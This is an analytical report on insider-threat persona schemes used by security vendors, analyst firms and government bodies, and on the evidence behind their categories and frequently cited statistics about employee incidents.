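# Insider Personas in Industry Security Frameworks and the Evidence Behind Them

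## The main persona schemes and how they compare

An insider persona is a named type of employee, such as the "pawn" or the "lone wolf", that represents many incidents in which someone with legitimate access harmed an organisation. Security vendors, analyst firms and government bodies publish sets of these personas, some with three and others with ten. Security teams use them to explain risks to managers and to decide where to put staff and money. The sets only partly overlap. Their creators started from different material (case records, survey categories, professional judgement), and the same label can refer to quite different people in two sets.

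### Insiders, personas, incidents and motives

CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Resources include people and buildings as well as networks. This definition covers everyone on the payroll and many people who have left, whether or not they have done anything wrong. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes a much narrower sense of *insider* that requires misconduct: someone inside the security perimeter who uses authorised access in a way that those who granted it did not approve.

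Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues surveyed the research literature in *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) and found that definitions of "insider" mostly describe a position someone holds, while definitions of "insider threat" describe something the person does with it. They add that the split between malicious and unintentional makes sense only for actions. A persona applies an adjective that fits an act, such as "careless", to a person. This may be harmless shorthand, but it is misleading if most people who do one careless thing are careful the rest of the year.

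Some schemes also include outsiders. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), a survey report sponsored by the security vendor DTEX, counts attacks by outsiders who steal an employee's login as insider incidents.

Types of person, types of incident and motives are different things. *A Field Guide to Insider Threat* (Casey, 2015), written for the chip maker Intel, sets thirteen types of person against nine types of event in a grid and marks the 60 pairings that Intel's research suggested were most likely. The people include the reckless insider, the supplier and the activist, and the events include accidental leaks, fraud, sabotage and espionage. The disgruntled insider is paired with all nine events, including accidental leaks, and espionage is paired with eight of the thirteen types of person. By Intel's assessment, knowing an insider's type therefore does little to narrow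 down what that person will do.

Verizon's *Insider Threat Report* (2019) separately lists seven motives: money, fun (which covers curiosity and pride), espionage, convenience, grudge, ideology and fear. The same act can have different motives. For example, a hospital worker might open patients' records out of curiosity or to steal identities.

### Four widely used schemes

IBM describes four personas, which it attributes to the analyst firm Gartner. The pawn is an employee whom an outsider manipulates into doing harm, often without the employee realising it. IBM's example is Ubiquiti Networks, where staff transferred $40 million to fraudsters in response to emails that seemed to come from senior executives. The goof means no harm but deliberately does something risky, believing they are exempt from security rules. The collaborator works with a third party, often a competitor or a foreign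 state. IBM's example is Greg Chung, who hoarded space shuttle documents at Boeing to send to China. The lone wolf does deliberate harm without outside influence.

IBM's example of a lone wolf is Edward Snowden, who leaked classified material about the US National Security Agency. He is an awkward example because, as Homoliak and colleagues point out, whistle-blowers usually act out of loyalty to their society or country. The researchers group such cases with malicious threats only for the purpose of classification.

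The research firm Ponemon Institute uses three "case profiles" in its *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020): the negligent or inadvertent employee or contractor, the criminal or malicious insider, and credential theft. In the 2026 edition, the negligent type includes people who ignore company policy and people who forget to install an update, so it combines Gartner's goof with people who make honest mistakes. The malicious type covers anyone who uses authorised access to data for harmful, unethical or illegal ends, with or without an outside partner. In credential theft, an outsider uses a legitimate user's stolen login, commonly obtained by phishing, which means sending a deceptive message to trick the user into revealing the password.

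Verizon's *Insider Threat Report Executive Summary* presents five personas from the telecommunications company's breach investigators. The careless worker breaks acceptable-use rules, mishandles data or adopts unapproved workarounds, without malice. The inside agent is recruited or bribed by outsiders to steal information for them. The disgruntled employee destroys data or disrupts the business. The malicious insider uses existing access to take information for personal gain. The feckless third party is a business partner who compromises security "through negligence, misuse, or malicious access". The scheme uses different criteria for different personas. It defines the careless worker by how they work, the inside agent by their relationship to an outsider, and the third party only by who employs them.

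Another IBM article, which relies on 2017 figures, has its own five types. Nonresponders are employees who keep making the same mistakes because security training has no effect on them. Inadvertent insiders generally behave securely but cause a breach through an isolated error. Insider collusion means working with a malicious outsider. Persistent malicious insiders steal for money or other personal benefit, frequently as a second income and often slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms. Disgruntled employees commit sabotage or steal intellectual property. Verizon's list also includes disgruntled employees, but there the label covers destruction and disruption, not theft.

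The definitions differ on four questions: whether the employee knowingly broke a rule, whether they meant harm, whether an outsider took part, and whether the employee did anything at all. "Either" means the definition allows both answers.

| Scheme | Persona | Knowingly broke a rule? | Meant harm? | Outsider took part? | Employee acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, via IBM | Pawn | Usually not | No | Yes | Yes |
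| | Goof | Yes | No | Not required | Yes |
| | Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Lone wolf | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ponemon Institute | Negligent or inadvertent employee | Either | No | Either | Yes, or failed to act |
| | Criminal or malicious insider | Yes | Usually | Either | Yes |
| | Credential theft | Either | No, though the thief did | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Verizon | Careless worker | Usually | No | Either | Yes |
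| | Inside agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Disgruntled employee | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| | Malicious insider | Yes | Gain is the aim | Not required | Yes |
| | Feckless third party | Either | Either | Either | No, a partner firm did |
| IBM | Nonresponder | Either | No | Often | Yes, repeatedly |
| | Inadvertent insider | Either | No | Either | Yes |
| | Insider collusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
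| | Persistent malicious insider | Yes | Gain is the aim | Not required | Yes |
| | Disgruntled employee | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes |

Gartner's four personas give the firmest answers, but they leave a gap. None of them covers an insider who doesn't know the rule, means no harm and acts without an outsider's prompting. An employee who emails a spreadsheet to the wrong address is not a pawn, because nobody deceived him, and on a strict reading he is not a goof either, because he didn't knowingly break a rule. IBM's wording would include him, because it allows that goofs may be "ignorant" or incompetent as well as arrogant, but it thereby drops the type's defining feature, that the goof knows he is breaking a rule. *Our Approach*, from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, calls this person the mistaken insider. It distinguishes him from the negligent insider,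 who knows the rule and does not care, and from the outsmarted insider, whom an adversary has deceived.

Credential theft is also an odd persona because it describes a method of attack, and the insider is only the owner of the login. For example, a thief might log in with an employee's reused password, found in a list stolen from another company, without the employee doing anything on the day of the attack.

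### One incident, many labels

In a hypothetical case, a researcher copies unpublished results to a personal cloud account to work on them at home, knowing that company policy forbids it. Three weeks later an outsider sends a message that imitates the cloud service, the researcher types the password into a fake login page, and the outsider downloads the files.

In Gartner's scheme, the researcher is a goof on the first day and a pawn three weeks later. IBM's example of a goof is a user who puts sensitive personal data in a cloud account for easy access, knowing that this violates policy. IBM counts people who give their credentials to an impostor as pawns.

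Ponemon's scheme labels the copying "negligent" and the download "credential theft". The second label fits poorly because the stolen password opened a private account and the thief never entered the employer's systems. Someone still has to choose between the two, because each incident carries only one label. In the 2020 edition, the counts for the three profiles add up exactly to the total number of incidents. The available labels can also change between publications. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), the sponsor's announcement of the 2026 results, calls the third type "outsmarted employees" and includes credential theft within it, so the category is now named after the thief's victim instead of the thief.

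Verizon's investigators would probably say "careless worker" both times. Copying files home is an unapproved workaround, and Verizon's full report includes a case of employees who appeared to have entered their passwords on bogus sites among its examples of careless workers. The label is less certain for the researcher's copying, which resembles two acts that the report classifies differently. The report gives convenience as the motive for downloading sensitive data to a USB drive for use at home, which makes the act intentional misuse. But it also uses emailing confidential spreadsheets home for weekend work as an example of "miscellaneous errors", which it excludes from its scope on the ground that errors have no motive.

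Under IBM's five types, the researcher is an inadvertent insider at both moments, because that persona covers both storing intellectual property on insecure personal devices and falling for phishing. "Inadvertent" is a strange word for someone who knew the policy. If the researcher had fallen for several phishing messages before, the better label would be nonresponder, even though the incident itself would be the same.

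Other publishers add more names. IBM's *What are insider threats?*, a later page, has three types. It lists both falling for phishing and bypassing controls to save time under negligent insiders, and adds that negligence often produces "compromised" insiders. TechTarget's *6 types of insider threats and how to prevent them* gives an employee who clicks a malicious link as its example of a compromised insider. The security vendor Cyberhaven has a persona called the Adventurer, whose telltale sign is syncing company data to personal cloud accounts. Maayan, in *How to Mitigate Insider Threats*, divides insiders into turncloaks, pawns and imposters. He counts any careless insider as a pawn, including one who forgets a flash drive. By his definition, the researcher is a pawn from the first day, before any outsider is involved.

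The persona assigned to an incident can depend on when and how the employer discovers it. If a monitoring tool catches the copying on the first day, the case is classed as a goof. If an investigation starts when the files turn up for sale and works backwards, it is likely to find the phishing message first, and the case is then classed as a pawn or a stolen credential.

Small changes to facts that don't appear in a log can also change the label. If the researcher was also talking to a competitor about a job and wanted the results for that, the copying would look identical, but Verizon would classify the researcher as a malicious insider. If a contractor employed the researcher, Verizon's label would be feckless third party, whatever the reason for the copying.

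### Four tests of a persona scheme

A scheme can still be useful if it gives several answers for one incident. Its value depends on how well evidence supports its categories, and four tests cover most of this: derivation, agreement, coverage and prediction.

Persona schemes differ in derivation, meaning whether their types were built from cases. A researcher can collect incidents and look for groups among them, or think up the groups first and then search for an example of each. With enough incidents, the second method will turn up an example of almost any group. Many schemes combine the two methods. Casey, for example, started from a library of ready-made characters that Intel had published in 2007, but also drew on case histories, incident databases and law enforcement records.

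Agreement measures how often two people choose the same type after reading the same case file without conferring. The raw rate of matching answers makes a scheme look more reliable than it is when one type is very common, because many matches happen by chance. On Ponemon's 2026 shares (53% negligent, 27% malicious, 20% credential theft), two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would match in about 39% of cases, since 0.53² + 0.27² + 0.20² ≈ 0.39. Statisticians therefore often report kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Coders who matched on 70% of files would score (0.70 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39), or roughly 0.5, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

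Ponemon's three types, which are roughly malice, mistakes and compromised accounts, may be hard to tell apart. Rex Booth, head of security at the software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from the other two.

A scheme's coverage is the share of real cases that fit one of its types. CERT, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that keeps files on insider cases, sorts malicious insider cases into sabotage, theft of intellectual property and fraud, and labels the rest "miscellaneous". Homoliak and colleagues report one CERT sample of 51 cases in which six were miscellaneous. Reporting these cases shows how many the three main types miss. A scheme can also avoid leftover cases by defining a type broadly enough to include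 them, as Verizon does with a third party who may be negligent or malicious, or by declaring the difficult cases out of scope.

A label is predictive if it tells people something they did not already know, above all which response will work. MITRE's behavioural scientists argue, for example, that sending a mistaken or outsmarted employee to remedial training, as if he were negligent, can backfire, because such people are likely to feel helpless and stop being vigilant. A trial could test this claim. Maayan takes nearly the opposite view, that it makes no difference to defence whether a pawn or an imposter caused the loss, since the company should protect the data either way. If he is right, sorting people into types adds little to a defence, even when people fit the types well.

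A scheme can do well on some of these tests and fail others. For example, if a scheme sorted insiders by the first letter of their surname, people applying it would almost always agree and every insider would fit a category, but the categories would predict nothing.

### What a persona can do without passing them

Casey calls his characters "caricatures" and argues that a sentence about a spy who impersonates a coworker to reach her files gets through to people better than one about lateral movement through a network. One of his personas, Anya, has taken on extra work after layoffs and posts internal specifications on a supplier website without realising that the public can read it. Casey says that these stories only illustrate the scheme, that each company should write its own, and that real people may not fit any of his categories.

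Anya can serve that purpose without being typical, as long as she is believable and gives a manager a clearer idea of how a leak happens. A security team that has considered only fraud and revenge learns something from her even if nobody knows how many insiders are like her.

A persona can also guide what supervisors watch for without classifying employees. MITRE's *Supervisors as a Security Sensor* describes personas for particular jobs in sectors such as biotechnology and higher education. Behavioural scientists build them from structured interviews with at least 20 people in each role and with their supervisors. Each persona describes the stresses of the job and the worrying behaviour that a supervisor could easily miss. MITRE insists that this is not a "profile". The persona describes the job, and the supervisor still has to look at the individual who holds it.

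Problems arise when a publisher reports how often a persona causes incidents. In its article on Gartner's four personas, IBM states that goofs cause almost 90% of insider incidents. Unlike Anya's story, this claim about frequency depends on agreement and coverage. Someone had to go through a set of incidents and decide, for each case like the researcher's, whether to count the copying or the phishing.

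## Schemes built on expert judgement

Analysts and security staff often build persona schemes from experience. They talk to clients, read case reports, try out products and settle on the types that seem to recur. This can produce good categories, because experienced people notice real patterns, but calculating percentages also requires a set of incidents and a rule for sorting them. Gartner's four personas now circulate with percentages, and the public knows both second-hand, chiefly through one IBM article.

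### Tracing Gartner's four personas

IBM writes in an article that Gartner "classifies insider threats into four categories" but names no research note, analyst or date. The writer, a product marketing manager for IBM's security-monitoring software QRadar, then advises companies to gather their logs in such a system. IBM revised the article after the July 2020 attack on Twitter and again in July 2021, so the four personas existed by July 2021 at the latest. ARCON, another security vendor, also attributes them to Gartner, but its wording is so close to IBM's that it hardly counts as separate evidence.

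An older version has only three personas. According to CIO Australia, the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan divided insiders who compromise security into pawns, collaborators and lone wolves in a talk at the firm's security summit in National Harbor, Maryland. Litan already used Edward Snowden as the example of a lone wolf. The talk very probably dates from June 2016, because Gartner held that year's summit in National Harbor from 13 to 16 June (Gartner, 2016) and Litan published an article on the same theme on 22 June.

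Litan's list does not include the goof, the persona that IBM later blames for almost nine in ten insider incidents. Somebody added it between 2016 and 2021, but neither IBM nor ARCON says who or on what basis.

The evidence in *Insider threats escalate and thrive in the Dark Web* (Litan, 2016) came from Gartner's clients. They told the firm that disgruntled employees were selling their services to criminals on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software, and that revenge was a bigger incentive than money. At the summit Litan mentioned a group of 60 chief information and security officers who saw this recruitment growing, and showed a screenshot of a bank employee looking for help to spread malicious software. These witnesses are informed, but they know only about the insiders they have caught or heard of. Their alarm was also new, as Litan writes that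 two years earlier private-sector clients would barely utter the words "insider threat". The alarm about recruitment may explain why the scheme divides deliberate insiders by whether an outsider took part rather than by what they stole or broke.

Litan's 80% figure appears in two versions, and neither comes with a count. In the article, clients estimate that about 80% of insider *techniques* are already known. According to CIO Australia's account of the talk, rules and behaviour monitoring can catch about 80% of *insiders*, and anomaly detection can find the rest. The second claim is much stronger, because a company can know a technique well and still miss most of the people who use it.

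### From deliberate insiders to careless users

Litan's Gartner colleagues Anton Chuvakin and Eric Heidt published *Understanding Insider Threats* in May 2016, a month before Litan's talk. It counted only people who deliberately stole, misused or destroyed data or systems. That definition excluded most pawns, since an employee who unknowingly lets an attacker in does none of these things deliberately. In July, *Hunting Insider Threats* (Blankenship, 2016), written for the rival analyst firm Forrester, counted accidental as well as malicious misuse and attributed 39% of the previous year's data breaches to insiders. Analysts that summer were therefore using "insider threats" to refer to three different groups of people.

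The security vendor Imperva objected to the narrow definition. *What I Think Gartner’s Approach to Insider Threats is Missing* praises the Gartner note but argues that it should include careless insiders and compromised insiders, meaning employees whose accounts an attacker has taken over. It says Imperva had begun studying what its products could do about insiders about two years earlier. The research and customer trials that led to its CounterBreach product line convinced the company that malicious insiders were only part of the problem.

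The post gives one example of each extra type. In the careless case, a database administrator opened a sensitive database through a service account, a powerful login meant for software. Nobody reported any loss, but Imperva worried that the administrator could have taken anything and sold it, because such accounts hide who is using them. In the compromised case, someone who normally used one database tried to enter another with three different accounts and eventually succeeded. The user turned out to be an outside hacker with an employee's credentials.

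These cases show that carelessness and stolen accounts are dangerous, but Chuvakin and Heidt didn't have to deny that to write about something else. The cases don't show how common either problem is, yet Imperva concludes that both are at least as much of a threat as malice. The first case may not need a wider definition, because using the wrong account is deliberate misuse if Gartner's words are read literally. Imperva reads those words as requiring malice.

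The administrator, the hacker and the employee who steals all leave the same kind of trace, an unusual route into a database. A company that sells software for spotting such traces therefore has a practical reason to put them in one category. The *2017 Insider Threat Intelligence Report* (2017) from Dtex Systems, now styled DTEX, counts outside attackers as insiders partly because "catching them requires the same tools and strategies". This is a sensible way to organise a monitoring product, and it also gives the product more to detect. It is a weaker basis for classifying people, because after an alert the company has to treat a hacker, a thief and a hurried administrator quite differently.

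Imperva (2016) also attached numbers to its types in an infographic. It lists insider misuse, at 10.6% of confirmed breaches, under "malicious users", miscellaneous errors, at 8.1%, under "careless users", and malware and hacking, at 54%, under "compromised users". Malware and hacking are methods of attack, and many such attacks need no employee's account, so the 54% does not show that compromised insiders are by far the largest group.

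By February 2022 Gartner had adopted nearly the same three types. DTEX's *Exploring the Gartner Rule of Three for Proactive Insider Risk Management* (2022) describes a research note by the Gartner analysts Paul Furtado and Jonathan Care that lists careless users, malicious users and compromised credentials. Nothing suggests that Imperva influenced Gartner. The analysts were different, and Ponemon Institute had been using a similar split since at least 2016. The note also lists three threat activities (fraud, data theft and sabotage) and three goals (deter, detect and disrupt), so the format may partly explain why there are three types. DTEX liked the scheme but added a fourth type, the "super malicious insider", who has the technical skill to steal undetected and inside knowledge of the employer's defences. It then referred readers to its own report on such people.

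The change removed the distinction Litan had considered most important. Collaborators and lone wolves are both classed as "malicious users", so a company that sorts its cases this way no longer records whether an outsider took part.

Gartner also changed its definition of carelessness twice. As DTEX describes the 2022 note, careless users either don't know good security practice or bypass it to work faster. DTEX's *The Future of Insider Risk Management* (2025) reproduces the definitions from Gartner's market guide of March 2025, in which the careless user "accidentally exposes" data and the malicious insider intentionally steals or sabotages it for personal or financial gain. An employee who knowingly breaks a rule to save time fits neither definition, though the four personas classed this employee as a goof. The four personas had no category for someone who makes an honest mistake, which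 the 2025 definition of the careless user covers.

Phishing victims also changed category. In *The rise of insider threat*, Furtado illustrates the careless user with a health insurer that fell for a phishing campaign because of a single misclick. Under the four personas, the person who clicked would be a pawn.

| Date | Gartner analysts | Types | Includes honest mistakes? | Includes knowing rule-breakers who mean no harm? | Includes outsiders with a stolen login? |
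|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Chuvakin and Heidt | Deliberate insiders only | No | Arguably | No |
| Probably June 2016 | Litan | Pawn, collaborator, lone wolf | Only if an outsider tricks the employee | No | No, but a tricked employee is a pawn |
| By July 2021 | Unknown | Pawn, goof, collaborator, lone wolf | Only if an outsider tricks the employee | Yes | No, but a tricked employee is a pawn |
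| By February 2022 | Furtado and Care | Careless user, malicious user, compromised credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| March 2025 | Predovich and Gopal | The same three | Yes | Not on a strict reading | Yes |

A percentage calculated under the definitions in one row of this table does not carry over to another row. Analysts may reasonably change their definitions as they learn more, but none of them explains in public which incidents prompted a change. Gartner describes its own publications as opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact", in a notice that DTEX prints beneath its summary.

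### The claim that goofs cause almost 90% of incidents

IBM states that 95% of organisations have employees who are actively trying to bypass security controls and that goofs cause almost 90% of insider incidents. It gives no source for either figure.

The most likely origin of the second is Verizon's 2015 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual count of security incidents from many contributors. eDiscovery Daily's *Almost Thirty Percent of Data Security Incidents are Due to Human Error* (2015) quotes the passage. Verizon observed that the common denominator across the four largest patterns, "accounting for nearly 90% of all incidents", was people "goofing up, getting infected, behaving badly, or losing stuff". The four patterns, which total 90.4%, were miscellaneous errors (29.4%), crimeware (criminals' malicious software, 25.1%), insider misuse (20.6%) and physical theft or loss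 (15.3%).

Verizon was making a joke with a serious point, that people are involved in nearly everything that goes wrong. The 90.4% is a share of all 79,790 incidents in the data, including attacks by outsiders, not of insider incidents alone, and "goofing up" refers to just one of the four patterns. Even that pattern fits the goof badly, because its most common errors, sending information to the wrong person and publishing private data on a public server, usually involve no deliberate breach of a rule.

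Verizon's numbers can't produce IBM's claim even with generous assumptions. Suppose that every error is the work of a goof and every case of insider misuse is malicious. The goofs' share then depends on which other patterns count as insider incidents:

| Patterns counted as insider incidents | Patterns counted as the work of goofs | Goofs' share |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and misuse | Errors | 29.4 ÷ 50.0 = 59% |
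| Errors, misuse, theft and loss | Errors, theft and loss | 44.7 ÷ 65.3 = 68% |
| All four | All except misuse | 69.8 ÷ 90.4 = 77% |

In the last row, every malware infection and every stolen laptop is counted as an employee's goof, and the total is still 13 points short of 90%. Some insider misuse is surely goof-like too, since people break rules for convenience, but more than half of it would have to be goof-like to close that gap.

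The claim may have reached IBM through a vendor. In 2017, Dtex Systems restated Verizon's finding as "people are the common root cause in 90 percent" of the security incidents that result in data breaches. This turned a common denominator into a root cause and applied the figure only to incidents that led to breaches. Only 2,122 of Verizon's incidents, fewer than 3%, were confirmed breaches, and the largest pattern among those was intrusion into shops' payment systems, at 28.5%. That pattern is not one of the four in Verizon's finding, so those four accounted for at most 71.5% of breaches, not the 90% Dtex claimed.

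The same Dtex report contains a 95% figure about employees and security tools, so it has both halves of IBM's sentence. The link is likely but not proven. HR Dive pairs Dtex's 95% with a different figure from the consultancy Willis Towers Watson, which attributed 90% of cyber risks to human error alone. IBM could have started there, but its "almost 90 percent" is closer to Verizon's "nearly 90%" than to a flat 90, and Verizon's passage is the one that mentions goofing up. Even if IBM did rely on the HR Dive pairing, its claim would be no better supported, because a share of all cyber risks is not a share of insider incidents either.

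Other statements from Gartner suggest a smaller share. A Gartner passage in Sign In Solutions' *Strategies for Midsize Enterprises to Mitigate Insider Risk* states that insiders are 2.5 times more likely to make an error or lapse in judgement than to misuse their access maliciously. If this is a ratio of incidents, errors and lapses make up about 71% of the combined total (2.5 ÷ 3.5), while a 90% share would require a ratio of nine to one. The abstract of Gartner's *内部不正対策のマーケット・ガイド* (2024), a Japanese edition of its market guide to insider risk, attributes most insider threats to mistakes or carelessness but gives no percentage. IBM's own article on five insider types attributes 64% of incidents to inadvertent insiders and credits Ponemon for the figure. It therefore seems safe to say that people who mean no harm cause most recorded insider incidents. These sources don't show how many of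 those people knowingly broke a rule, as a goof does.

### The claim that staff at 95% of organisations bypass controls

The other half of IBM's sentence has a clearer origin. It matches a Dark Reading headline, *95% of Organizations Have Employees Seeking to Bypass Security Controls*, almost word for word. The article quotes Rajan Koo, a senior vice president at Dtex, on "employees actively trying to bypass security controls", the same phrase IBM uses.

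The number comes from Dtex's 2017 report, which, according to its press release, analysed risk assessments from 60 of the company's enterprise customers (Dtex Systems, 2017). In 95% of the assessments, staff were researching, installing or running tools for testing security or finding vulnerabilities. That is 57 companies if each had one assessment. All 60 had let a vendor of monitoring software look for risky behaviour, which companies are more likely to do if they suspect a problem. Some of the staff may also have been security engineers doing their jobs, and Dtex warns that analysts should judge the use of hacking tools against each user's role.

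The share of organisations where someone tries to bypass controls is a poor guide to the share of employees who do. One such person is enough to put a company among the 95%, and larger companies are more likely to have one. Suppose that one employee in 500 tries to bypass controls in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a company with 1,500 staff has at least one is 1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. The statistic could therefore hold even if 99.8% of employees made no such attempt.

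It is easy to confuse the share of companies with the share of employees, as Dtex did. It reported that 87% of *companies* saw employees using personal email on company machines, but its press release gave the figure as 87% of *employees*.

IBM also changed the meaning of the behaviour by citing the 95% in its description of goofs, who mean no harm. Dtex Systems discusses the same finding in its chapter on malicious users and calls security bypass the first step towards data theft or other destructive behaviour. Koo acknowledged in Dark Reading that some people only want to save time by using a favourite tool that their employer blocks. An assessment that records the tool but not the reason for using it can't show whether the user is a goof or malicious, so the statistic supports neither persona.

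The figure also varies from year to year. Bisson (2018), writing for IBM's security news site, reported that in Dtex's next edition, 60% of assessments of customers and prospective clients found attempts to get round security through private or anonymous browsing. A year later the figure was 95% again. TechRadar's *How to detect and defend against insider threats*, by a Dtex employee, gives this as the share of assessments that detected bypass attempts through anonymous browsing, private networks or the anonymising browser Tor. IBM may have taken its figure from that later edition, though the wording suggests the 2017 one. The changes more likely reflect what Dtex counted each year than a real drop in bypass attempts in 2018.

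### The claim that 62% of malicious insiders want a second income

According to IBM's article on five insider types, "a Gartner study on criminal insider threats" found that 62% of malicious insiders used stolen data to supplement their income ("second streamers"), 29% stole information after quitting or being fired, and 9% simply wanted to commit sabotage. Only 14% of persistently malicious insiders held leadership roles, and about a third had access to sensitive data.

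The study is probably Chuvakin and Heidt's note of May 2016. Infosecurity Magazine's *Research*, a news item about an Imperva survey, quotes the note's finding that many malicious insiders do not intend to leave and "prefer to turn their access to information into a second income stream". The item also mentions 140 real incidents, which come from Imperva's survey and not Gartner's sample. Imperva also questioned 250 British IT professionals.

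IBM gives no sample size for the 62%. Shares of 62%, 29% and 9% could come from as few as 34 cases (21, 10 and 3) or from thousands. With a random sample of 34, the margin of error around 62% would run from roughly 46% to 78%. How the analysts found their cases matters at least as much. Police files, for example, would over-represent insiders who sold what they stole, while a survey of employers might turn up more sabotage, which is hard to overlook.

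The three labels also overlap. "Second streamer" describes a motive, while the 29% group is defined by when its members stole, so somebody who resigns and then sells the customer list belongs in both. The percentages add up to 100%, however, so each insider received only one label.

In Gartner's other evidence from the same year, Litan's clients ranked harm and revenge above stealing money, whereas sabotage accounts for just 9% in the figures IBM reports. The two can be partly reconciled, because Litan describes employees who take revenge by selling their services to criminals, and an analyst who has to choose one label could classify them under either income or revenge. The 62% therefore depends on a coding rule that IBM's readers don't see.

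This number deserves more scrutiny than the other two because a company might act on it. If most malicious insiders intend to stay, close monitoring of people who have handed in their notice will miss most of them. In 2017 Dtex Systems gave customers nearly the opposite advice, which was to watch the first and last two weeks of employment because 56% of organisations had seen potential data theft by people joining or leaving. Both figures could be right, since Dtex counted organisations with at least one suspicious case and Gartner's figure is a share of malicious insiders. Neither shows how a company should divide its attention.

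### Intel's field guide

Intel's 2015 scheme also depends on expert judgement, but Casey publishes enough of it for readers to criticise. It began with the 2007 threat agent library, which described 22 archetypes of people who might harm the company, from industrial spies to untrained employees, with eight parameters for each. Intel intended the library to give risk managers standard definitions, so that two of them discussing a spy would mean the same kind of person. A few years later Intel added a method for narrowing the many conceivable attacks to those that a given agent could realistically carry out and that would hurt the company. It also added a parameter for motivation.

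For the field guide, Casey's team combined the library and the method with material from CERT and other research groups. They then searched records of real cases for the most common types of insider and the ways those insiders usually did harm. From this work they built the grid of 13 agent types and nine event types, with 60 likely pairings.

Casey sorts the 13 types by intent. Three are non-hostile, eight are hostile, and suppliers and partners are "unknown" because they might do harm either by accident or on purpose. Casey separates two non-hostile types that Gartner's definitions have repeatedly merged or dropped: the reckless insider, who knowingly bypasses safeguards to work faster, and the untrained or distracted insider, who misuses them by accident. The third non-hostile type, the outward sympathiser, uses the employer's systems to attack somebody else for a cause, and has no equivalent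 in any of the vendors' schemes.

Intel published the whole grid, so readers can check how well it distinguishes the types. It marks 60 of the 117 possible pairings of 13 agents and nine events as "most likely", just over half. Several types also have identical rows. The reckless insider and the untrained or distracted insider are both marked for accidental leaks, misuse and product alteration. Suppliers match partners, and insiders working for a competitor match those working for a foreign state. The 13 types therefore yield only ten different sets of expected events. The distinctions may still be worth keeping, since training might help an untrained employee and do nothing for a reckless one, but the grid does not test that. The grid is more informative about rare events such as violence, for which it marks only three types: the irrational individual, the disgruntled insider and the terrorist.

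Casey does not say how many cases Intel examined, which ones they were, or how often an agent had to appear with an event for the grid to mark the pair, so another team could not rebuild the grid. The grid also differs from the detailed profiles, which suggests uneven work. The supplier's profile lists three event types, while the grid marks six. The profile of organised crime includes violence, which the grid leaves blank, and omits physical theft, which the grid marks. Readers can spot these discrepancies only because Intel published both versions, and they have no comparable way to check Gartner's four personas.

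Casey calls the agents "caricatures", and the word fits, because each exaggerates a few features to make the type easy to recognise. The thief, for example, is defined in full as an "opportunistic person with profit motive". The caricatures help explain insider threats to managers. For analysts who need to measure something, Casey provides separate formal definitions, in which an insider threat is the potential for harm, an insider event is the realisation of that potential, and insider risk is the organisation's level of exposure.

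Intel's sample personas are more fictional still, which is why Casey says they are not part of the guide. Each one puts an agent type into a particular situation that leads to an event. Jon, an outward sympathiser, has family in a region at war. He installs hacking tools on a company server to attack the opposing country, which retaliates with a cyberattack and seizes his employer's local offices. Tom owes gambling debts to a crime syndicate and pays them off by passing on the shipping schedules of secret prototypes, which the syndicate then hijacks. The guide claims only that sympathisers are likely to misuse systems and that organised crime is likely to steal goods. Jon's family and Tom's debts are invented to show one way each might happen.

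IT-Online reported that Jonathan Care, a Gartner analyst who later co-authored the three-type scheme, echoed Casey's advice by telling security chiefs to write their own personas. According to the report, he also told them to use their organisation's past insider incidents to test how well prepared they were.

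## Cost surveys and the three-way split

Unlike Gartner's personas, the three-way split between negligence, malice and credential theft has published incident counts behind it. Ponemon Institute has counted incidents of each type in seven editions of its insider cost study since 2016. Security vendors pay for the study and publicise it. Ponemon describes its method at length, and readers can check much of the arithmetic.

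### From an interview to an annual cost

Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* (2022) gives the fullest account of the method and repeats most of the 2020 edition's wording. Ponemon recruits organisations that have had at least one "material" insider incident. For the 2022 edition, it interviewed 1,004 people, including security chiefs, IT managers, technicians and finance staff, at 278 of these organisations.

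The interviewees estimate what their organisation spent on seven activities: monitoring, investigation, escalation to management, incident response, containment, later analysis and repair. For each activity, they mark their best guess at the direct cost on a line between a lower and an upper limit, both of which they can move. They then estimate indirect costs, such as staff time, and the cost of lost business. Ponemon doesn't ask for accounting records. It says using the line protects confidentiality and increases the response rate.

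These estimates cover four consecutive weeks, so Ponemon multiplies them by 13 to get annual figures. It also counts each organisation's incidents over the past 12 months and sorts them into the three types. The annual cost of a type is the average number of incidents of that type multiplied by their average cost. In 2022, negligence cost 13.7 × $484,931, or about $6.6 million, and the three types together totalled $15.4 million.

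Only organisations that had an insider incident qualify, so the result is an average for those organisations. Press coverage can obscure this limit. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* (2026) first claims that routine employee activity costs $19.5 million a year "per organization" and mentions the condition only in the next sentence. If half of comparable organisations had no insider incident that year, the average across all of them would be $9.75 million.

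### What multiplying by 13 does to a large incident

Suppose a company spends $200,000 on insider incidents in an ordinary four weeks, or $2.6 million a year. One year an engineer leaves with a set of designs, and dealing with it costs an extra $2 million, all within a single four-week period. The true cost for the year is $4.6 million. Ponemon's estimate would be ($0.2 million + $2 million) × 13 = $28.6 million if its interview covers those four weeks, and $2.6 million if it covers any other four.

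The errors cancel out over many companies if the four weeks fall at random. One company in 13 would report $28.6 million and the other 12 would report $2.6 million each, for an average of $4.6 million. But a company may be more willing to talk about insider incidents just after a serious one, and its staff will remember that month better. If a third of such companies described their bad month, the average would rise to about $11.3 million, nearly two and a half times the true figure.

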